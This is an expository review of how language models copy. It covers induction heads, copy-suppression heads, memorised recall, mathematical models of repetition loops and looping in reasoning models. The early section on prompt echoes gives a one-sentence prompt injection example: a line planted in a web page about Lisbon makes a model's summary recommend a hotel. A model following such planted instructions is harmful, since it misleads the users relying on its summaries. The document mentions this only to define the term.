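# Copying mechanisms behind repetition loops and verbatim regurgitation in language models

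## How language models copy from the prompt and recall from training

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one and adds it to the passage. Training sets the program's internal numbers, called weights, by making it predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the passage changes between uses. The passage consists of the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far. Copied text can therefore come from the passage or from the weights.

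Language models routinely copy from the prompt and recall text from training, and this is usually useful. A summary, for example, has to reuse the names in the article. Repetition loops and regurgitation are cases where the copying is unwanted. In a repetition loop, the model outputs the same sequence of tokens over and over. A model writing a travel guide might repeat the sentence "The museum is open daily" until it reaches the program's length limit. In regurgitation, the model outputs training text word for word although that text is not in the prompt. Given only the first line of a common software licence, for example, it might reproduce the next three paragraphs exactly.

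A prompt echo occurs when a model copies its prompt without being asked to. For example, a user asks a small chat model what to cook with leftover rice, and the reply opens with the user's question. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026), a study of this behaviour in small chat models, counts an echo as full if the continuation begins with the complete prompt, and as partial if it begins with at least 40 percent of the prompt's tokens and then diverges. Prompt injection is a related but more serious problem, in which someone hides instructions in material the model processes and the model follows them. For example, a line planted in a web page about Lisbon makes the model's summary recommend a particular hotel.

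### From logits to text

For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*T* is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can choose. If there are only three possible tokens, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first token's probability to about 88 percent, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 55 percent. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling approaches the same behavior as the temperature approaches zero. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales those probabilities and draws from that set. With *p* at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, it excludes the third token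 in the example.

The decoding rule matters because a copying mechanism acts only on the logits. Suppose a component adds 1.1 to the logit of the second most likely token, raising its probability at a temperature of 1 from 26 percent to about 51 percent. Sampling at that temperature would pick the token about twice as often as before, while greedy decoding would go from never picking it to always picking it. A failure rate measured under one decoding rule is therefore a poor guide to the rate under another. Greedy decoding is useful in research because it removes chance from the output. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, used it so that any change in the answer would come from their intervention.

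### Attention heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built in layers. Each position in the passage has its own long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token at that position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits. Because components add their outputs to the same stream, researchers can estimate how much a single component directly raises or lowers a given token's logit.

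Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, while attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. An earlier word can influence a later prediction only through attention heads. A head compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, and the better the match, the more attention that position gets. The head then adds up what it reads at those positions, weighted by attention, and writes the result into the current position's stream. Where a head attends and what it moves depend on different sets of weights, so researchers can study them separately.

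### The induction circuit

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described the best-known copying mechanism, which the same group at Anthropic had first found in very small transformers. The mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers. For example, a model might process the sequence A B C A, where each letter can stand for any token.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies over what it finds. The stream at B now contains the information "follows A", and the stream at C contains "follows B".
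2. In a later layer, the induction head works at the last position, the second A. Its query matches keys that carry the label "follows A", so its attention lands on B.
3. The head copies the identity of B into the stream at the last position, and B's logit rises.

If the model then outputs B, the same steps favour C, because the stream at C carries the label "follows B", and then A again. If the network contained nothing else, the circuit would continue A B C A by repeating the sequence endlessly. In a real model, many other components also affect the logits.

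The circuit needs two layers because a single head computes its attention from the two positions it compares, and the token B on its own contains no information about what came before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each key included some of the previous token's key. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop induction heads, then showed the improvement in prediction that usually comes with them. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, they also saw signs of a second version of the circuit, in which the early head fetches the position of the earlier A and the induction head attends to the position after it.

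Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, added a replication to the paper. His team replaced the attention of the heads in a two-layer model with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's usefulness remained. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 percent for the first head. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 percent, and also allowing matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 percent. The textbook description is therefore good, but it leaves part of the induction head unexplained even in a tiny model. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) explains part of the remainder by proving that a two-layer circuit can match softly, giving some weight to contexts that match only in part.

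The rule works for any A and B, so it helps with names and phrases that were not in the training data. It also predictably causes errors when A is followed by something new. When Olsson and colleagues ran models on the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models with induction heads were better at predicting the repeated name "Dursley" but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

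### Testing a head for induction

To find induction heads in a large model, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, and repeated the sequence four times. Grammar and world knowledge don't help predict the next token, but from the second round onwards copying predicts it perfectly. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives, from each repeated token, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. A separate copying score measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, on a scale from −1 to 1. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that both attends in this way and raises that logit.

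*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head's prefix-matching score ranged from 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. The number of induction heads in a model is much less certain because it depends on the cut-off. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.3 and counts 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that only 7 of 1,024 heads pass both the prefix-matching and copying tests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta. A higher count does not mean better copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, the models with a purpose-built copying module have only 4 induction heads but copy better than the ordinary ones.

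Many later experiments rank heads by prefix matching alone. This is a weakness because the score measures where a head attends but not what it writes. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a measure of this kind is worse than one covering the whole head at identifying the training examples that build induction. Some heads attend exactly as an induction head would but then make the attended token a less likely prediction.

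The test also misses copying that works by other means. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) removes the cue for copying B by changing A B … A into C B … A. Induction heads then keep between −1 and 4 percent of their push towards B, while the copying heads in the study keep 7 to 26 percent. The copying heads therefore promote a token partly because it appeared earlier, regardless of what came before it.

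### Ablation and activation patching

A high score shows that a head can copy random tokens. To find out whether the head also causes a particular output, researchers intervene in the running model.

Ablation switches a component off and measures what changes. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points out that this can cause disruptions of its own, because the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero there. Other methods replace the output with the component's average output (mean ablation) or its output on some other text (resampling). If a behaviour disappears under ablation, it depended on that component, at least in that setting.

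In-context learning means picking up patterns from the prompt without any change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, and they ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, they called the ablations only suggestive that induction heads are the main mechanism. They had no ablations for their larger models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, so their hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models rested on correlation. Induction heads appear in the same short window early in training in which in-context learning improves. *Reading Without a Reader* gives another reason to be cautious about the hypothesis. Removing the top induction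 head from a 70-million-parameter model lowered a copying-based measure of in-context learning by 1.41, but removing the MLP layer beside it lowered the measure by 2.16.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) define the technique as overwriting some of a model's internal activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different input. If the output moves towards what the other input would have produced, the patched component probably carries the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

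*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) shows both how patching can be useful and how it can mislead. Dahiya and Blondin gave models the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". An early training snapshot of Pythia 160M, a small open model, favours "John", with the correct name's logit averaging 0.753 below the repeated name's. When they replaced the activity at the second "John" with activity from a sentence that had a different name there, the correct name's logit rose to 0.200 above the repeated name's. Random noise of the same size raised it to 0.167 above, so most of the effect came from destroying the original activity at that position and little came from the new name.

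Dahiya and Blondin needed a narrower patch to show copying. They selected a set of heads that hurt performance and changed only what those heads read at the *first* mention of the repeated name. The heads' contribution moved to the substituted name, and they called them copying heads only once they had this evidence.

Results of this kind also depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference text, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in a review of the method. A patch can change behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. Removing copying also does not give a model a better way to answer. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), silencing the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia models cut accuracy on combinations the prompt had shown from 0.66 to 0.26 in one case and from 0.81 to 0.56 in another. Accuracy on new combinations,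 where copying gives the wrong answer, rose only from 0.03 to 0.07 and from 0.05 to 0.11.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that language models can copy a word token by token or as a whole, much as a person can copy "windowpane" letter by letter or read the word and then write it down. They looked for both methods by patching activations in four open models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters.

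Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts containing a run of random tokens, then a word that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), then the same random tokens again, so that the model could copy the word. In a second version, they replaced the first half with different random text, which left nothing to copy. They saved each head's output just before the word was due in the intact prompt, inserted it at the same place in the altered one, and measured the effect on the word's second token. A head that makes "ax" more likely this early must carry more than "w", and presumably carries the whole word. They called these concept induction heads. They found token induction heads by using random tokens in place of the word, and these heads make only the next token more likely.

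The two groups have few heads in common, and they attend to different tokens. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", a token head attends to "window", the next token to copy, while a concept head attends to "ane", the word's last token.

The ablations separate the two groups of heads more clearly. Feucht and colleagues had the models continue lists of ten words, either copying them or giving translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, mean ablation of the concept heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect surface copying. Ablating the token heads left the model unable to copy nonsense strings but still able to translate. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either group of heads can do it. Results for the two other recent models were similar. In Pythia, the effect of removing token heads was less clear.

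Feucht and colleagues then ablated 32 token heads and asked models to copy whole sentences. Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase. It changed "in many cases" to "many times" and moved a phrase to the end of the sentence. Llama-3-8b, given a short piece of Python code, wrote a different program that does the same thing. These are examples, not a measured rate, and the researchers chose to ablate 32 heads because that number brings out the effect without stopping the copying altogether. If a later experiment silences induction heads and a loop or echo stops being word-for-word, the model may still be repeating the content by the other route. A test that counts only exact matches would miss that repetition.

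### Heads that push against copying

Some heads suppress copying instead. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyzes one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again. The head responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering the word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

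The study is unusual in covering ordinary web text and not just a handful of prompts. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except the steps just described, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's output remained. They found the same behaviour in the weights. For about 85 percent of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten the head suppresses most. The head also ranked first in GPT-2 Small for pushing down the correct continuation on repeated random tokens, so it is one of the heads that attend like an induction head but suppress the continuation instead of promoting it. The evidence outside the GPT-2 family is thinner, though McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. They offer only conjectures about why such heads exist, including that suppression keeps the model from being overconfident. Removing the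 head's direct effect shifted GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

Runaway repetition inside a model could therefore come from copying that is too strong or suppression that is too weak. Suppression also hides part of the damage from ablating a copying head, because the suppression heads after it have less to suppress and so suppress less. On a name-completion task like the one with Mary and John, this accounted for 39 percent of the compensation that McDougall and colleagues saw after removing the main copying heads. Other sources included backup heads that begin to copy when the main ones stop. Because of this compensation, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a head did not matter.

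### Recall from the weights

This machinery can only supply text that is already in the passage. When a model continues a software licence from its first line, the wording has to come from the weights, and MLP layers seem to be essential to storing it. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a small model whose attention heads were frozen during further training could still memorise sequences that occurred often enough. But attention heads also take part in recall, so copying and remembering do not divide cleanly between the two components. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) tests a model on prompts that give a different capital city from the one it has memorised, and identifies one attention head that pushes towards the prompt's answer and another that pushes towards the memorised one.

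Researchers can influence whether a model answers from the context or from memory. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a separate circuit for each. Multiplying the strongest attention to the context by ten in the top three attention layers of the context circuit shifted a model from answering from memory to answering from the context.

Farahani and colleagues tried to switch models from copying to recall and from recall to copying. They collected 7,642 cases in which a false answer appeared in either a relevant or an irrelevant sentence, and took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. Adding that difference to the residual stream suppresses copying, and subtracting it induces copying. In Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, adding it restored the true answer on up to 66 percent of questions from one benchmark where a confident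 false statement had misled the model. Subtracting it made the model copy a false answer from a vague sentence on up to 34 percent. Despite this lower success rate, their title describes copying as easier to induce than recall because it took an intervention one tenth as strong and worked from several places in the input. Restoring recall worked only at the tokens of the false answer and made the model's text markedly less fluent. Both effects were much weaker in the smallest model, OLMo-2, which has a billion parameters.

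All of these experiments on recall versus copying concern a single fact with a short answer. A regurgitated page is longer and may depend on more than one process. Once the model has recalled the first sentence, that sentence is part of the context, and an induction head can match against it if the text repeats itself, as a licence or a song does. In a repetition loop, induction can explain every cycle after the first, but something else has to produce the sentence the first time. In a prompt echo, the words plainly come from the prompt, but we still need to explain why the model copied them when nothing called for it. For each failure, we should therefore ask which process starts it, which keeps it going, and whether removing the copying heads makes it stop.

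## Mathematical accounts of why a loop sustains itself

As long as a model stays in a repetition loop, the loop itself determines the context at every step. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, use this fact to compute a loop's chance of survival exactly. Let *Qₙ* be the probability of completing one more cycle when the context already holds *n* of them. It is the product of the probabilities of the cycle's tokens, and the chance of *m* further cycles is

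Qₙ × Qₙ₊₁ × … × Qₙ₊ₘ₋₁

This holds for any model and any decoding rule, so it doesn't explain anything by itself. An explanation has to include why *Qₙ* is high and whether it changes as *n* grows.

### Words with high inflow

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) traces repetition to the statistics of language. It analyses a Markov chain, a process that chooses each word based only on the word before it. *Bᵢⱼ* is the probability that word *j* follows word *i*. The inflow of word *j* is the sum of *Bᵢⱼ* over all *n* words *i* in the vocabulary.

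Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 words, and 300 of them lead to "the" with probability 0.4 while the rest never do. The inflow of "the", which is the sum of the probabilities leading to it, is then 120. The average word's inflow is at most 1, because the probabilities leaving each word add up to at most 1. A chain that starts at a random word moves to "the" in one step 12 percent of the time and to the average word at most 0.1 percent of the time. After leaving "the", the chain will probably return soon. Each return closes a loop, and the text repeats if the chain takes the same route twice in a row.

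Fu and colleagues measure the tendency to repeat with an "average repetition probability":

R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here *ζn* is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, adds up each word's probability of returning to itself after 2*k* steps, enough for two laps of a *k*-step loop. Summing the series gives their main bound, which holds if *ζn* exceeds the largest eigenvalue of *B*² in absolute value:

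R = tr(B²(ζnI − B²)⁻¹) ≤ ‖B²‖∗ / σₙ(ζnI − B²)

The numerator is the sum of the singular values of *B*², and the denominator is the smallest singular value of the matrix in brackets. Inflow enters when they replace the denominator with something easier to read, the smallest value over all words *i* of

ζn − ½(rᵢ + cᵢ)

where *rᵢ* and *cᵢ* are the sums of row *i* and column *i* of *B*². The column sum is the word's inflow over two steps. When it goes up, the denominator shrinks and the ceiling on *R* rises.

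A higher upper bound on *R* does not mean that *R* itself is higher. The formula also gives no bound when any word's two-step inflow is too high. If three words can follow each word on average, the denominator is zero or negative once that inflow reaches 6. In any case, *R* is only a rough index of repetition, because its derivation squares the probability of an average path, while the paths that repeat are much more likely than average.

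Some evidence supports the account. Fu and colleagues found that measured repetition rose with *R* in a chain built from word counts in Wikipedia text. They also retrained a language model after merging high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, and the share of repeated word sequences fell from 0.215 to 0.156. But changing the vocabulary affects much more than inflow, so the drop may have other causes.

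The account does explain why greedy decoding loops in a single-word chain. Each word has exactly one successor, so unless the text ends, the chain must revisit a word within *n* steps and then repeat the same cycle forever.

Unlike a transformer, such a chain has no memory of earlier cycles. The word after "museum" has the same probability on the tenth cycle as on the first, so *Qₙ* is constant. If a cycle completes half the time, the chance of ten more cycles is about one in a thousand, so a long loop needs a cycle that was nearly certain from the beginning. By contrast, *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) describes an experiment that feeds a real model the same sentence up to 100 times and finds that the average probability of the sentence's tokens rises with repetition.

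Fu and colleagues also have a theorem for general models, which lets the transition matrix deviate from *B* at each step and shows that *R* probably stays close to its Markov value. But it assumes that the deviations are independent and average zero. An induction head violates both assumptions because it pushes towards the same continuation on every cycle, so the theorem doesn't cover the mechanism we most want to know about.

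Whether a loop exists can also depend on how much context the model receives. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, repeatedly gives a model only the last two tokens and takes the most probable next one. In many models, this process ends up repeating one token forever. With the last 16 tokens instead of two, these single-token loops disappeared in four of six models.

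Two later papers relate transformers to Markov chains more directly. Ildiz, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, prove that a one-layer attention model samples from a Markov chain whose transitions the prompt reweights, and that its output can collapse onto a few tokens. An ordinary induction circuit needs two layers, so this repetition arises without one. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, argue that even a deep transformer approaches a Markov chain whose state is a single word as the context grows. They assume that the inputs keep the same statistics throughout and follow a symmetric, bell-like distribution. In that limit, attention retains only the overall covariance of the context, not which tokens were in it. This excludes copying by an induction head, which has to find one particular earlier token. Text that falls into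 a loop also violates the assumption of constant statistics.

### A worked example of copying feedback

Copying makes *Qₙ* grow, because each cycle adds another example to copy. The numbers here are an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose that a cycle has five tokens, that each starts 2 logits behind all the alternatives together, and that each earlier occurrence adds 1. After *n* occurrences the token's probability is

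p = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − n))

| Earlier occurrences | Probability of the next token | Probability of the whole cycle | Whole cycle at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

A phrase goes from very unlikely to hard for the model to stop repeating, even though each occurrence increases the model's tendency to copy it by the same amount. After one occurrence this tendency is still weak, so something other than copying probably has to produce the second occurrence as well as the first.

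The last column treats all the alternatives as a single token, so a temperature of 2 exactly halves the gap. With 100 equally likely alternatives that have the same total probability, the final figure would be about 0.003 instead of 0.37, because a higher temperature raises the probability of each one relative to the loop's token. Top-p sampling can have the opposite effect. Chen and Wang prove that with a threshold above one half, it removes every alternative once the probability of the loop's token reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the loop in the table becomes inescapable after five occurrences.

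Without top-p, a loop's long-run behavior depends on how the push grows. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats the gap between the loop's token and its best rival as the depth of a well. If the gap grows by a fixed amount per cycle, then at any temperature the loop has a positive chance of never ending. In the illustration, that chance is about 68 percent after five occurrences. If the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of cycles, the loop can last forever only below a certain temperature. If the gap levels off, the loop always ends eventually, but at low temperatures the expected time until it ends grows like exp(gap / temperature). For a gap of 3.6, that factor is about 37 at a temperature of 1 and about 1,300 at 0.5.

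Farid's measurements on GPT-2 suggest that the gap levels off. The median gap at the weakest point of the cycle was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. It grew by about half a logit per cycle at first and a tenth of a logit per cycle later, so the illustration's constant increase is reasonable only for the early cycles.

A rising curve does not prove that induction heads are responsible. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) offers another explanation with a toy model. When one training example in a thousand was a trace that loops forever, the probability of continuing a loop climbed towards 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed roughly flat. If ordinary traces repeat a loop one time in ten, then after three rounds the text is as likely to come from an endless loop as from an ordinary trace. The model has learned that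 text which has already looped tends to keep looping. Induction heads might carry out that inference, but the calculation doesn't depend on them.

### The induction head toxicity argument

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, name the responsible component directly. They use activation patching to score each head's importance, *I*, which is the share of the correct token's lost logit that comes back when they restore that head's activity in a text corrupted to prevent copying. They label the top 2 percent of heads on a synthetic copying task as induction heads. The toxicity ratio at step *t* is

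τₜ = (sum of |I| over induction heads) / (sum of |I| over all heads)

They call a step toxic if the ratio reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.65.

Their first lemma states that once a step is toxic, the expected ratio at the next step is at least as high. The second concerns entropy, *H*, which measures how uncertain the next token is and equals zero when one token is certain. It states that under toxicity the expected fall in entropy from one step to the next is at least

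k × τₜ × log |V|

where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary and *k* is a positive constant. Wang and colleagues conclude that entropy decays exponentially and the output becomes repetitive.

They mark the proof of the first lemma as informal, and it only describes the feedback. Dominant induction heads make the pattern more likely, which makes copying a better strategy, which keeps those heads dominant. No equation connects the next-token probabilities to the ratio. The argument also leaves out heads that suppress copying, like the one McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Such heads could respond more strongly as a repetition builds up.

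The second proof has a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues calculate that the entropy after a toxic step is small, about ε log |*V*|, where ε is the probability left for all tokens outside the pattern. They use log |*V*| for the entropy before the step, but that is the maximum possible entropy and occurs only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. From any other distribution, entropy falls by less than the proof requires. Even if one step began from a uniform distribution, the next could not, because the first would have left the distribution sharply peaked.

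The paper's own measurements start far from uniform, with initial entropies of 5.2 in normal text and 4.8 under toxicity. A uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would have an entropy of log |*V*|, or about 11.9. The lemma still fails over a long loop if *k* is smaller. With *k* at 0.01 and the ratio at its threshold, entropy would have to fall by at least 0.077 per step, so a model starting at 4.8 would reach zero within about 62 steps. A fixed minimum fall is also not exponential decay, which slows as entropy decreases.

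The proof also assumes that ε is at most 1 − τₜ. This treats a share of causal influence as a share of probability, but the definitions don't link the two. So the lemmas don't establish that dominant induction heads cause loops. The ratio may still be a useful measurement, and Wang and colleagues find that it rises during repetition.

### Collapse onto an attractor

The attractor account describes a loop in terms of the path the model's predictions follow, and doesn't specify which component of the model produces it. An attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards from nearby and then stays in, such as the resting position of a pendulum with friction. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, describe degenerate text as a sudden and generally irreversible collapse onto an attractor of lower dimension.

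The correlation dimension is calculated from the model's state at each step, which is the list of log-probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. *S*(ε) is the fraction of pairs of steps whose states lie within a distance ε of each other. If *S*(ε) grows in proportion to εᵈ at small distances, *d* is the correlation dimension. It is 1 for points spread along a line and 2 for points spread over a surface. A perfect loop whose probabilities no longer changed from one repetition to the next would revisit the same few states, so its dimension would be zero. The measured dimension averaged 6.27 for ordinary encyclopedia articles and 1.83 for explicitly repetitive texts.

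These figures show that repetitive text occupies fewer dimensions, but not that anything traps the model there. The measure works on text that the model only reads, and in one test GPT-4o wrote the repetitive passages while a different model supplied the probabilities. Incoherent passages scored 3.96 in that test, almost as low as the 3.80 for repetitive ones. Demonstrating an attractor would require disturbing a looping model and checking whether it returns to the loop.

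Models can sometimes escape a loop, so "irreversible" is also too strong. Chen and Wang show that sampling without truncation always leaves some chance of escape, and Farid reports a GPT-2 run at temperature 0.55 that entered two loops, stayed in each for over a hundred tokens and left both. Farid also points out that the full context grows with every token and so never returns to an earlier state, which means that only the recent part of the text can cycle.

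Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, concede that attractors are generally not well defined for language models, but offer a simple model of how the trapping might work. A point jumps around a plane, and at each step the average of its past positions biases it towards the left or the right. Above a critical temperature the point wanders everywhere, but below that temperature an early drift to one side reinforces itself and the point stays there. As in the copying example, history feeds back into the next step, but no tokens are copied. They present the model as a qualitative picture, not as a derivation from the transformer.

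In the same paper, they adjusted the temperature throughout generation to keep entropy constant, and the text still collapsed below a critical entropy. A loop therefore does not require a steady fall in entropy, contrary to what the toxicity argument implies. The result is still compatible with copying feedback, because raising the temperature can hold entropy steady while the copied token's lead in logits keeps growing.

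### Where the predictions differ

In a single-word chain, the number of earlier cycles should not affect the chance of another. Under copying feedback, each cycle makes the next more likely, at least until the effect levels off. Replacing the earlier copies of a phrase with unrelated text, while leaving the latest word in place, would also distinguish the two accounts. It would not change the chain's next-word probabilities, but it would remove most of the feedback that keeps a copying model repeating.

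The inflow and copying-feedback accounts also differ on which words can loop. If inflow is the cause, loops should form disproportionately on high-inflow words, even after controlling for word frequency. Vera Zúñiga's endpoints matched this prediction in only one of 13 models. Copying feedback should sustain any sequence that has occurred often enough, including random tokens.

Switching off the induction heads should flatten the rise in *Qₙ* if those heads supply the feedback, but should have little effect if inflow does. If the toxicity argument is right, the induction heads' share of influence should rise before the output becomes repetitive.

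The attractor account is compatible with copying, since copying could create the attractor. But the two accounts differ on what should happen after a small disturbance, such as forcing one wrong token into the middle of a cycle. If the loop is a true attractor, the model should return to it from a range of nearby states, whereas an induction head can resume the loop only when the text again contains something it can match.

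## Loops observed in generated text

Researchers can test some of these predictions using only the text a model writes and the probabilities it assigns. The early measurements come from GPT-2 and similar models. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns. They continued it with beam search, which tracks several candidates at once and looks for the one with the highest total probability. With 32 candidates, the model named the university behind the discovery and then repeated that name over and over. With 64 or more, the most probable continuation was to stop immediately. Sampling from the full distribution avoided the loop but produced nonsense.

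Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase became more probable with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

*Learning to Break the Loop* measured this self-reinforcement more systematically, in a model with 750 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers constructed the repetitions themselves, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of randomly drawn words. In all three sets, more than 90 percent of the words were more probable the second time a sentence appeared than the first. With further repetitions, the probabilities rose almost without interruption until they levelled off. Both the rise and its appearance in random words fit the copying-feedback account.

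When sentences were repeated, the probability of those that were more probable to begin with rose faster and ended higher. This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops, since it favors probable sentences, which reinforce themselves most. In 100-word continuations by the same model, 44.2 percent of four-word sequences were duplicates under greedy decoding. Top-p sampling with *p* at 0.9 seemed to solve the problem for these short passages of prose, reducing duplicates to 1.4 percent, compared with 1.1 percent in human text.

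### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, a paper from MIT, Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin, tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-unit stretch of text at least 20 times.

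All nine models looped under greedy decoding, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Larger models looped less. Among three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its output, the looping rate under greedy decoding was 76 percent with 1.5 billion parameters, 49 percent with 7 billion and 37 percent with 32 billion. The OpenThinker3 models, distilled from QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent of responses with 1.5 billion parameters and 10 percent with 7 billion, while QwQ-32B itself looped in 4 percent.

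These rates depend heavily on the definition of a loop. When the researchers counted any stretch of 10 units that appeared 10 times, the smaller OpenThinker3 model's rate rose from 30 to 84 percent. They read the additional cases and found that nearly all were harmless, such as a formula the model needed repeatedly.

Looping also depended on the difficulty of the problem. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8 and compared greedy responses to the hardest and easiest thirds. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped on 51 percent of the hard problems and 13 percent of the easy ones. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more often on the easy problems. They often reached the answer and then repeated a statement that they would now present it until they ran out of tokens. This happened more often on easy problems because the models solved more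 of them.

The paper attributes the student's more frequent looping to imperfect learning, because a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more often than the teacher. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't identify which errors cause the loops.

In one looping response, the smaller OpenThinker3 model (the student) was calculating a probability about pairs of letters and kept restating that each pair was in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher continue it. Under greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's and 1 of the student's contained a useful insight into the problem.

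On another problem, the researchers cut the text after the student had already circled several times and begun to repeat a line of sums. This time the teacher got stuck in the same loop in all five greedy continuations. A model that rarely loops on its own can therefore loop when it continues repetitive text, as one would expect if copying sustains the loop. This is only one example, though, and the student's text was also confused in other ways.

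### A graph task that produces loops

To isolate the effect of learning errors, the same researchers trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on walks through small graphs. A walk goes from a start node to a hub with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. In the training data, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

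Jumping back is easy to learn. Choosing the right branch is hard, because the network would have to look ahead to the end of each one. If it cannot tell the five branches apart, the best it can do in training is to divide the 0.7 equally among them, giving each 0.14. The jump back keeps its 0.3 and is now the most probable single step. Greedy decoding takes it, returns to the hub and takes it again. In general, if an easy step has probability *p* and the correct step looks the same as *n* − 1 others, the easy step wins whenever

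p > (1 − p) / n

The trained network behaved much like this. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal in 5.48 percent of cases, whereas guessing a branch would have succeeded in 20 percent. With shorter branches it learned to choose correctly and almost stopped looping. In the researchers' analogy, jumping back is like restating a known fact in a proof, and choosing a branch is like finding the next real step.

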